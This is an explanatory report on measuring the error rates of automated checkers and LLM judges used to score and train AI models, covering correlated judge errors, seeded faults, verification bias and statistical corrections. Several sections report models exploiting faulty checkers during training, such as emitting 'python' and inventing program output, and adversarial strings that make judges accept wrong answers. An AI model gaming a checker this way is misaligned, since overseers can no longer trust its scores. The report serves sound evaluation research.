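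The judges wrongly accepted work when they treated partial evidence as full compliance. In a condensed example, an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant rightly refuses but cites the hidden rule as its reason, which breaks the requirement. The judge accepts the response because the assistant refused. Judges also wrongly rejected work when they added conditions that weren't in the rubric.

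The more common mistake depends on the judge and the material. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions and more permissive about research reports, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Testers therefore can't correct for a judge's bias by assuming that all judges are lenient.

Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compliant work accepted and the share of non-compliant work rejected. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the discrimination gap. The best judges reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding sessions, so their gaps were 0.89 and 0.79. The human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as one group of people. Both were less accurate on the coding sessions.

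Small models can also check answers well when they have the reference answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best agreed with the recorded verdicts 89.55% of the time. But those verdicts came from matching rules, which sometimes reject right answers, so a judge that correctly accepted such an answer would have been marked wrong.

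Judges can also become less reliable as the models they mark improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) of a judge that had no reference answers. The judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, and a single pair of error rates would hide these differences.

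### Nine judges, two votes

Testers often combine several judges to reduce mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, but only 90% if they always make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

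*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

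Part of the correlation may come from the items, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. If 55 people chose one reading and 45 another, nine judges who prefer the minority reading are all counted as making the same error. But Kohli found an equally low value, 2.0 effective votes, on a task where judges pick the better of two responses. The comparison with the best member is also slightly unfair to the panel, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which judge was best.

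Laddha and colleagues report a similar result for small judges. Panels of three were only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge, and letting the judges debate made them less accurate.

Even the three leading judges in Peng and colleagues' study, which shared only 16% to 21% of their errors, had more errors in common than chance would produce. Suppose two judges each err on 10% of cases, and overlap is the share of cases both get wrong out of those at least one gets wrong. If the judges erred independently, the overlap would be about 5%. An overlap of 20% corresponds to a correlation of 0.26. At that correlation, three judges' votes are worth about two independent votes.

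Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less, because it averages out random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

### Random errors in training

Developers also use checkers to train models, where the pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. In GRPO and similar methods, the checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

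Random errors weaken this signal but needn't reverse it. The discrimination gap is the average score of right responses minus the average score of wrong ones. If 40% of verdicts flip at random, both error rates are 0.4 and the gap falls from 1 to 0.2. The signal is then a fifth as strong, but it still favours right responses.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by flipping the rewards for a random 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With half the rewards flipped, which makes the gap zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the gap was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't predict every model's behaviour.

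Qwen may tolerate bad rewards partly because it has memorised test questions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. When Wu and colleagues tested models on truncated MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Training with bad rewards could have brought out what the model had already learned, though researchers still disagree about the explanation.

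*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found a difference between the two families when it replaced reference answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still did well on new problems when almost all of their training answers were wrong. Llama models received high rewards but did less well on new problems, apparently because they had learned the wrong answers.

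### Errors a model can learn

A model can learn to write whatever a checker wrongly accepts, but it can't learn to cause errors that occur at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because they could mark this task perfectly, they were able to add known errors to the checker and observe the effect. One faulty checker accepted every response that contained the word "python", even if the answer was wrong.

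The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer after training with different checkers. Before training, it was right 20.6% of the time.

| Checker used in training | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
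| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

At the start, an ordinary response earned a reward about one time in five, while a response with "python" always earned one. Training therefore reinforced the word and the habits that went with it. The model began to write program code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. "Certainly" did less harm because it usually opens an ordinary worked solution. But once almost every response earned a reward, the rewards could no longer drive improvement.

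Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take each response's true reward, subtract the average for its group and divide by the group's standard deviation. They then average these scores over all responses that contain the phrase. Suppose two responses in a group of four are right, so the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that occurs only in a wrong response has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that occurs in all four has 0.

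The effect also depends on how common the phrase is before training. When the checker rewarded "reason step by", a common phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.13, the model OLMo3-7B learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem, and fell to 2%. The model reached 89% when the rewarded phrase was "Let me verify", which had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common, because it stopped using the phrase before it could exploit the error.

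The checker's error rate at the start doesn't predict how training will turn out. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted both. Training still went worse, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low. A fault that harms one model can also be harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never triggered the error linked to the word "python" because it never wrote that word during training.

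False negatives did less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every response in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Such errors usually delayed training rather than ruining it, but a model cannot learn a topic if the checker rejects every answer on it.

Egashira and colleagues put these errors in on purpose, and real checkers may be harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when C. Zhang trained a model with MBPP's incomplete tests, its rewards were too high but its accuracy on other problems didn't suffer. Wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common over 800 training steps. But when the checker was an LLM judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed after the model found responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

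## How do you build a test for a checker?

A tester can find many of a checker's faults with little effort by using answers that need no judgement to label. Cases that people have to label take more work, so it makes sense to collect them only once the checker gets the first kind right.

### Reference answers and empty answers

Every known-answer test comes with correct reference answers. The tester submits them to the checker as if a model had written them, and the checker should accept every one. Laboratory scientists call such a sample a positive control. If it fails, something is wrong with the equipment, whatever the other results are.

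Schaeffer and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they scored their MATH experiments with the LM Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI's popular program for running benchmarks. The program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. After they and the program's developers fixed the fault, the solutions scored 100%. The program's scores for this task from before 23 August 2025 may therefore be wrong. If it rejected models' correct answers as often as it rejected the reference solutions, a model that solved 80% of the problems would have scored about 56%.

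If a worked solution exists, the tester should submit all of it rather than just the final answer, such as "6". This tests whether the checker can find the final answer in the text, as well as whether it can compare that answer with the correct one.

A checker that accepted everything would pass this control too, so the tester also needs negative controls, which the checker must reject. Examples are a blank response, a lone punctuation mark and the reference answer to a different question. A program can make thousands of these mismatched answers by shuffling the reference answers among the questions and discarding any that equal the question's own reference answer.

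LLM judges can accept even responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who gave judges single symbols, such as a colon, and stock openings with no answer after them. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Newer judges may do better, and testing one takes only minutes.

The test should count crashes separately. A checker that crashes on every blank response accepts none of them, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero even though it never judged any of them.

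### Rewritten and corrupted answers

A program can make many more cases from each reference answer by changing it. Some changes keep the value the same and others make the answer wrong, so the right verdict for each case is known in advance. The table shows some cases for an item whose reference answer is 3/4.

| Submitted answer | Right verdict | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Accept | Decimals |
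| 3/4. | Accept | A full stop at the end |
| 6/8 | Accept, unless the question asks for lowest terms | Unreduced fractions |
| 75% | Depends on the question | Percentages |
| 4/3 | Reject | Swapped numbers |
| −3/4 | Reject | A wrong sign |

The test's makers need to decide how to treat the cases with conditions. If the checker rejects 6/8 and they haven't decided whether it counts, the problem is a gap in the rules rather than a fault in the checker.

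Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four set-ups of mathematics checkers. Acceptance rates for equivalent rewrites ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, but they are not fully comparable because Xin scored each set-up only on the forms it is claimed to handle, which left between 22,953 and 31,266 cases for each. The rates also depend on 2,000 reference answers that Xin invented to cover rare notation. Without those, the rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the second-placed set-up moved into first.

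Results for each form of answer are more useful than a total score. In its default setting, Math-Verify, a library from the company Hugging Face, accepted every unreduced fraction but rejected 37% of the answers with altered spacing or punctuation. Another checker, which compares text, then numbers, then algebra, gave no verdict on any unreduced fraction. The breakdown also shows what to repair. When an evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, Hugging Face attributed this to the difficulty of reading typeset formulas. In Xin's results, a full stop or a line break at the end of an answer was often enough to cause a rejection, which suggests a simpler fault.

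Corrupted answers should vary in size as well as form. The checker whose tolerance let through off-by-one answers accepted 206 out of 1,287 of them (16.0%). It accepted all of those with a reference answer of 10,000 or more and none of the others. A tester who used only school arithmetic problems, which have small answers, would probably have found no fault.

Neither kind of generated case gives the error rate in ordinary use, because models don't write all forms equally often and their wrong answers are usually more plausible than a swapped fraction. According to Gupta and Joshi, AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0% false-positive rate comes from artificially corrupted answers, so its rate on a model's own mistakes may be higher.

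### Mutants for software tests

When the checker is a suite of software tests, the tester corrupts a program instead of an answer. In mutation testing, the tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. A surviving mutant often reveals something the tests don't check.

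Suppose a program lets children under 6 travel free, using the condition "age < 6". One mutant has "age <= 6" instead. If the suite tests only the ages 3 and 30, both programs give the same results and the mutant survives, but adding a test for age 6 kills it.

Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. In a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one, for example, it makes no difference whether the program continues while the counter is below 10 or while it isn't equal to 10. Testers leave these mutants out of the score:

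mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − mutants equivalent to the original).

If a suite kills 38 of 50 mutants and 4 of the survivors are equivalent to the original, the score is 38/46, or 83%. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the survivors.

Mutants reveal tests that are too lax. To find tests that are too strict, the tester can change a correct program in ways that don't affect what it does, such as renaming an internal function. The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified would have failed this check, because its tests import a function whose name isn't in the task description.

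EvalPlus, the 2023 project that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, alters the inputs instead of the program. A language model writes difficult inputs for each problem, and software then varies them to produce many more. Running the reference program on each input gives the expected output. The method works only if the reference program is right, because any mistake in it can put wrong expected outputs in the new tests.

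You don't always need to repair every test suite. Gupta and Joshi report that C. Zhang used 16 sample programs per task to predict where MBPP's tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### Real answers and real mistakes

Generated cases cover only the faults their author thought of. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a project that gave up its hand-written checker tests for a similar reason. The project trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. The researchers examined the programs' verdicts on real responses instead of the programs themselves. One researcher independently judged 177 responses and confirmed 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections.

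The researchers call the 2 wrong acceptances out of 101 a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%. Since 76 of the responses were wrong, the false-positive rate within the sample was 2 out of 76, or 2.6%. A second judge would have made the labels more reliable.

Mistakes that someone has already found and corrected are another source of real cases. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers from the preprint site arXiv whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. They used the papers to compare two ways of finding errors with a language model. The model either read the whole proof or first rewrote it as short, self-contained parts and then checked each part separately.

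On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps. On the papers, which are longer and harder, checking the parts separately found clearly more errors. A tester who used only the competition problems would have seen little difference in how many errors the methods caught.

The labels in such a collection are incomplete, because authors can disclose only the errors they know about. Any passage a checker flags outside the 109 counts as a false alarm, even if it contains a real error that nobody has noticed, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their false-alarm figures as upper limits. The measured share of errors caught may be too high, because errors that people have already found are probably easier to find than the rest. The corrections are public, so a model could have trained on them. Using papers corrected after the model's training cutoff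 would avoid this.

An exact rule can sometimes label real responses without human work. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested language models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with GPT-5 as the judge. For 227 of the problems the answer is a whole number, so a rule could check the judge's verdicts. The rule extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and its verdicts matched the judge's on 99.31% of those.

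In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted a response that the rule rejected, and in the other 132 it was the reverse. Park and colleagues see no systematic leniency in this, although chance alone would be unlikely to produce such an uneven split. The rule is the likely cause. In 463 of the disagreements, it had guessed which number in the text was the final answer. A wrong guess can make the rule reject a correct response, and the judge then looks lenient for accepting it. When the answer stood alone or in a marked box, the judge and the rule disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses.

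The high agreement is weak evidence about the other 112 problems, which have answers such as fractions and algebraic expressions. Park and colleagues needed a judge because of these answers. Testing the judge on rewritten fractions and expressions could provide some of the missing evidence.

### Planting faults to count the missed ones

A reviewer who searches a test for wrong reference answers can't tell how many they missed. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate how many faults in software remain undiscovered. The tester plants some faults, known as seeded errors, and sees what share of them the reviewer finds.

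Suppose a tester plants 20 wrong reference answers in a benchmark. The reviewer finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 40 wrong answers that were there already. If both kinds are equally easy to find, those 40 are also about 80% of their kind, so there were about 50 natural errors and 10 remain. In general,

estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors seeded / seeded errors found).

The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones. For example, the reviewer might find 80% of the planted errors but only 40 of the 80 natural ones. The formula would then give a total of 50 natural errors, so the tester would believe that 10 remain when 40 do.

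This problem can be large with LLM judges. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a judge mentioned earlier, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model in the study had answered each problem wrongly at least once, so the weaker model's errors didn't simply come from easier problems.

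Suppose a tester plants 100 of Llama's wrong solutions among Qwen3-32B's responses, which contain 100 wrong solutions of their own. At these rates, the judge catches 68 of the planted errors and 17 of the natural ones. Mills's formula then gives an estimate of 17 × 100/68, or 25 natural errors, a quarter of the true number.

A second reviewer can test the assumption. Suppose this person works alone and finds 30 natural errors, 18 of which the first reviewer had also found. This suggests the first reviewer finds about 60% of natural errors, compared with 80% of planted ones. Dividing 40 by 0.6 raises the estimate to 67. With so few cases, the difference between 60% and 80% could be due to chance. The new estimate may also still be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, which makes their overlap too large.

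Testers can reduce the problem by seeding errors that someone has corrected in the past, and by calculating a separate estimate for each kind, such as arithmetic slips and misread questions. In a 2014 study, René Just and colleagues compared mutants with 357 real software faults and found that 73% of the faults were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning that tests that catch those mutants tend to catch the fault too. Mutants are therefore a reasonable substitute for many real faults, but a suite that catches every mutant can still miss other faults.

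### Known cases in a person's ordinary work

People who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual. Blind insertion avoids this by mixing known cases into their normal work without marking them. For example, airport security uses software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

The share of wrong answers the checker sees also matters, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

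Reading a mammogram is very different from marking an answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the study gives a good reason to distrust a test batch of half right and half wrong answers if the grader normally marks a model that is right 98% of the time. Such a batch could make the grader seem more reliable than they are in daily work.

Keeping the planted errors rare makes the test slow. If a grader marks 200 responses a day and two of them are planted errors, it takes 50 working days to collect verdicts on 100 planted errors. The tester should also plant right answers, and format all planted answers like the rest, or the grader may learn to recognise them. An LLM judge that receives each response in a separate request, with no memory of earlier ones, can't become less alert because errors are rare.

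### How a checker's test goes stale

A test for a checker loses its value in the same ways as a test for a model. For example, if a team tries 20 prompts for an LLM judge on the same 200 labelled cases and keeps the best, luck inflates the winning score. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 94%.

Training a judge on known failures can make it look safer than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers, then trained the judges to resist them. In later experiments that trained another model on a judge's verdicts, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. But a new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. A test that reused only the old strings would have missed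 most of this remaining weakness. Similarly, a judge trained on a published test set could improve on those items and still fail on new ones.

Wrong answers can also become harder to spot as models improve. In case studies, Zhou and colleagues found that weak models tend to contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to spot. A stronger model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution reads like a right one. A test built from last year's models' wrong answers can therefore greatly overstate how well a judge catches the mistakes of this year's models.

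Some of the drop from 68% to 17% may come from bad labels. Zhou and colleagues labelled the solutions with Math-Verify and used an LLM judge to recover right answers that it had rejected. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the labels miss 2% of its right answers. About 15% of the solutions labelled "wrong" are then right, and a tested judge that correctly accepts them appears to miss errors. This would lower a catch rate of 68% only to about 58%, so it can't explain most of the drop. The result is limited to judging without reference answers, because the tested judge had none. Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers get worse in the same way.

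To guard against overfitting, the tester can hold back a random portion of the cases until the prompt is final. Generated cases are easy to replace, since the same program can rewrite new reference answers or apply new changes. When models start to make different mistakes, neither measure helps, and someone has to label a sample of current responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

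Comparing the groups shows what has gone wrong. Suppose a judge correctly rejects 96% of the wrong answers used for tuning, 90% of the sealed ones from the same collection and 78% of those in a new sample. The drop from 96% to 90% suggests overfitting, and the drop from 90% to 78% suggests that the mistakes have become harder to spot. The tester should compare results on right answers separately, because a stronger model gives more right answers, so a combined score could rise even as the judge misses more errors. If the judge is a commercial model, each test sends the sealed cases to its provider, so the tester has to replace them from time to time.

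## How are false-positive and false-negative rates estimated?

Generated and planted cases show which faults a checker has. To estimate how often it errs in ordinary use, a tester needs people to label a random sample of the responses the checker marks in that use.

### Drawing the sample

The tester first has to specify which responses the error rates describe, such as all of one model's responses to one benchmark, marked by one version of a judge with one prompt. Error rates change with the difficulty of the questions and the strength of the model, so rates from one set of responses may be wrong for another.

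Suppose people label 200 of 10,000 responses and find 130 right. Those labels alone show only that between 1.3% and 99.3% of all the responses are right, because the other 9,800 could all be wrong or all be right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive limits of this kind in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. If the tester picked the 200 at random, the true share very probably lies between 58% and 72%, since a share far outside that range would rarely produce such a sample.

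Labellers shouldn't see the checker's verdicts. If they know the checker accepted an answer, they may search it less carefully for mistakes, which makes the checker seem more accurate than it is. Mixing accepted and rejected responses in random order also keeps labellers from guessing the verdicts.

Responses to the same question are not independent cases, because the judge may make the same mistake on all of them if the reference answer is awkward. By the same formula as for a panel of judges with correlated errors, ten responses to one question are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent cases if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, 1,000 labels from 100 questions with ten responses each are equivalent to about 182 independent labels. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, avoided the problem by taking at most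 one response per question.

### Verification bias

Testers often look only at rejections, because those are the apparent failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered only problems that its model often failed. A sample of rejections can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate, because it contains no wrong acceptances. It doesn't give the false-negative rate either, because that rate is a share of all right answers, most of which the checker has accepted.

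Doctors tend to confirm a diagnosis with a costly second test mainly when the first test was positive, so hospital records contain few of the cases the first test missed. Statisticians call this verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it for medical tests in 1983.

A tester can sample accepted and rejected responses at different rates, as long as the error-rate calculation accounts for the difference. For example, if a judge accepted 7,000 responses and rejected 3,000, people could label 200 from each group.

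| | Right | Wrong | Responses that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 accepted responses | 181 | 19 | 35 |
| 200 rejected responses | 22 | 178 | 15 |

Each accepted response in the sample represents 35 responses, and each rejected one represents 15. The 19 wrong answers that the judge accepted therefore represent 665 responses, and the 178 that it rejected represent 2,670, so the false-positive rate is 665/3,335, or 19.9%. Without the weights, it would be 19/197, or 9.6%. The same weights reduce the false-negative rate from 10.8% to 5.0%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which works if the choice of responses to label depended only on the judge's verdict.

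Weights remove the bias, but the estimate is still less precise when too many of the labelled responses come from a small group. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the answers grouped by the model's reported confidence. With 200 labels, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when larger groups received more.

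### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the sample contains 100 wrong answers and the judge accepted none of them. Its false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *a*, the judge gets *n* independent wrong answers in a row right with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. The highest rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *a*)^*n* = 0.05, so *a* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

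If a judge accepts none of n wrong answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is approximately 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. For 100 wrong answers, the exact limit is 2.95%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 wrong answers, all of which the judge must reject. If the judge accepts one, the tester needs 473.

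Collecting that many wrong answers can take far more labels than these figures suggest, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, people have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen responses to find 300 wrong ones.

When there are some errors, the tester can use Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions. For 20 wrong acceptances among 100 wrong answers, the interval runs from 13% to 29%. For 5 wrong rejections among 100 right answers, it runs from 2% to 11%. The more familiar method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small counts. With no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the judge were certain to be perfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each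 group before calculating anything.

### When right answers are rare

Even a checker with low error rates can accept as many wrong answers as right ones when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 5% right. A checker with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% accepts, on average, 95% of the 50 right answers (47.5) and 5% of the 950 wrong ones (also 47.5). Half of the accepted answers are wrong, and the model's measured score is 9.5%, almost twice its true score.

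If half of the 1,000 answers had been right, the same checker would have accepted 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so only 5% of its acceptances would have been wrong. The share of wrong acceptances on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a hard one, even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

To keep that share to 5% on the hard questions, the checker could accept at most 2.5 of the 950 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 0.26%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would require testing the checker on more than 1,100 wrong answers without it accepting any.

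### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

Once a tester knows both error rates, they can work back from the measured score to the true one. Write θ for the true share of right answers and *q* for the share that the judge accepts. Let *s* be the share of right answers it accepts and α its false-positive rate. In these symbols, the formula for a reported score is

*q* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

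θ = (*q* − α)/(*s* − α).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge accepts 95% of right responses, 20% of wrong ones and 70% of all responses, the estimated share of right responses is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 66.7%.

The denominator is the discrimination gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing, so that *s* is greater than α. If *s* equals α, the formula divides by zero. Chance can also push the result outside the possible range. If the judge above accepted only 15% of a weak model's responses, the formula would give −6.7%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero.

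All three inputs are estimates. Suppose *q* comes from *M* verdicts, *s* from *n*₁ right answers and α from *n*₀ wrong ones. If these samples are independent, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/*n*₀] / (*s* − α)².

With 10,000 verdicts and a calibration sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000021, 0.000211 and 0.000178. Their sum divided by 0.75² is 0.00073. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 72%.

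Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled responses. Even with unlimited verdicts, the standard error would be 2.6 points. The uncorrected score of 70% has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so its interval is narrow and misses the true score. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true score, except at a few true scores where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

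The corrected score is less certain when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. If the judge accepted 75% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the same number of labels and verdicts would give the corrected score a standard error of about 10 points. The corrected score can then be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

The best mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration sample depends on the model. According to a formula by Choi and colleagues, *n*₁ and *n*₀ should be in the ratio θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) to (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α)). In the example this is 52 to 48, so an equal split is nearly ideal. For a model with a true score of 90%, it is 83 to 17. The tester doesn't know these values at the start, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten right and ten wrong answers.

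### Two systems, one set of error rates

The formula seems to avoid the expense of labelling a new sample for every model. The calibration sample can have a different share of right answers from the responses under test, provided that *s* and α are the same for both. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the judge and its prompt don't change.

The correction goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose models A and B both have a true score of 66.7%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either. It accepts 20% of A's wrong answers but 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The raw scores are 70.0% for A and 73.3% for B. If the tester measures the error rates on A and uses them for both models, the corrected scores are 66.7% and 71.1%. The correction has widened B's false lead from 3.3 points to 4.4,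 and collecting more verdicts would only make that lead look more certain.

In general, using another model's error rates adds an error of

[θ × Δ*s* + (1 − θ) × Δα]/(*s* − α),

where Δ*s* and Δα are the amounts by which the judge's acceptance rates for this model exceed the ones used. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives an equivalent formula and gives a real case. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, and a model called Mistral Large judged their reasoning.

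| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Right answers accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% | – |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Raw score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

Gemma was the better model, but the judge rejected a quarter of its right answers and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates made the comparison much worse, giving a 95% interval that put Gemma 19 to 49 points behind Qwen. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which was too wide to show which model was better. It was this wide because the judge accepted Gemma's right and wrong answers at similar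 rates.

Part of the judge's poor record comes from how Fiedler defined a right answer. The judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to accept it only if it was accurate and sufficient, but the true score is based on correct final answers. When Gemma reached the right option through faulty reasoning and the judge rejected it, Fiedler counted the rejection as a mistake. The case still shows what happens when testers apply one model's error rates to another, but it probably makes LLM judges look worse than they usually are.

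Finding no significant difference between two models' error rates doesn't make it safe to apply the same correction to both. On the mathematics questions, the judge's discrimination gaps for the two models did not differ significantly. The models were practically tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore wants reports to give both error rates for each model, with intervals, and to justify any correction shared between models.

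The shared correction doesn't always fail. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six models, and it reduced the bias in all six win rates. This result supports the correction, but because each model had its own calibration sample, it can't show that one model's sample would have worked for the others.

### Correcting the average instead of the error rates

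Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate *s* and α at all. It measures how far the average verdict is from the average label in a random sample, and subtracts the difference from the score:

estimated score = share accepted among all responses − average of (verdict − label) in the labelled sample,

where 1 stands for "right" and 0 for "wrong". A wrong acceptance adds 1 to the sum of differences and a wrong rejection subtracts 1.

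Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses. People label a random sample of 200 and find that the judge wrongly accepted 13 and wrongly rejected 7. Its acceptance rate in the sample is therefore too high by (13 − 7)/200, or 3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 70% gives an estimate that 67% of all the responses are correct, close to the true 66.7%.

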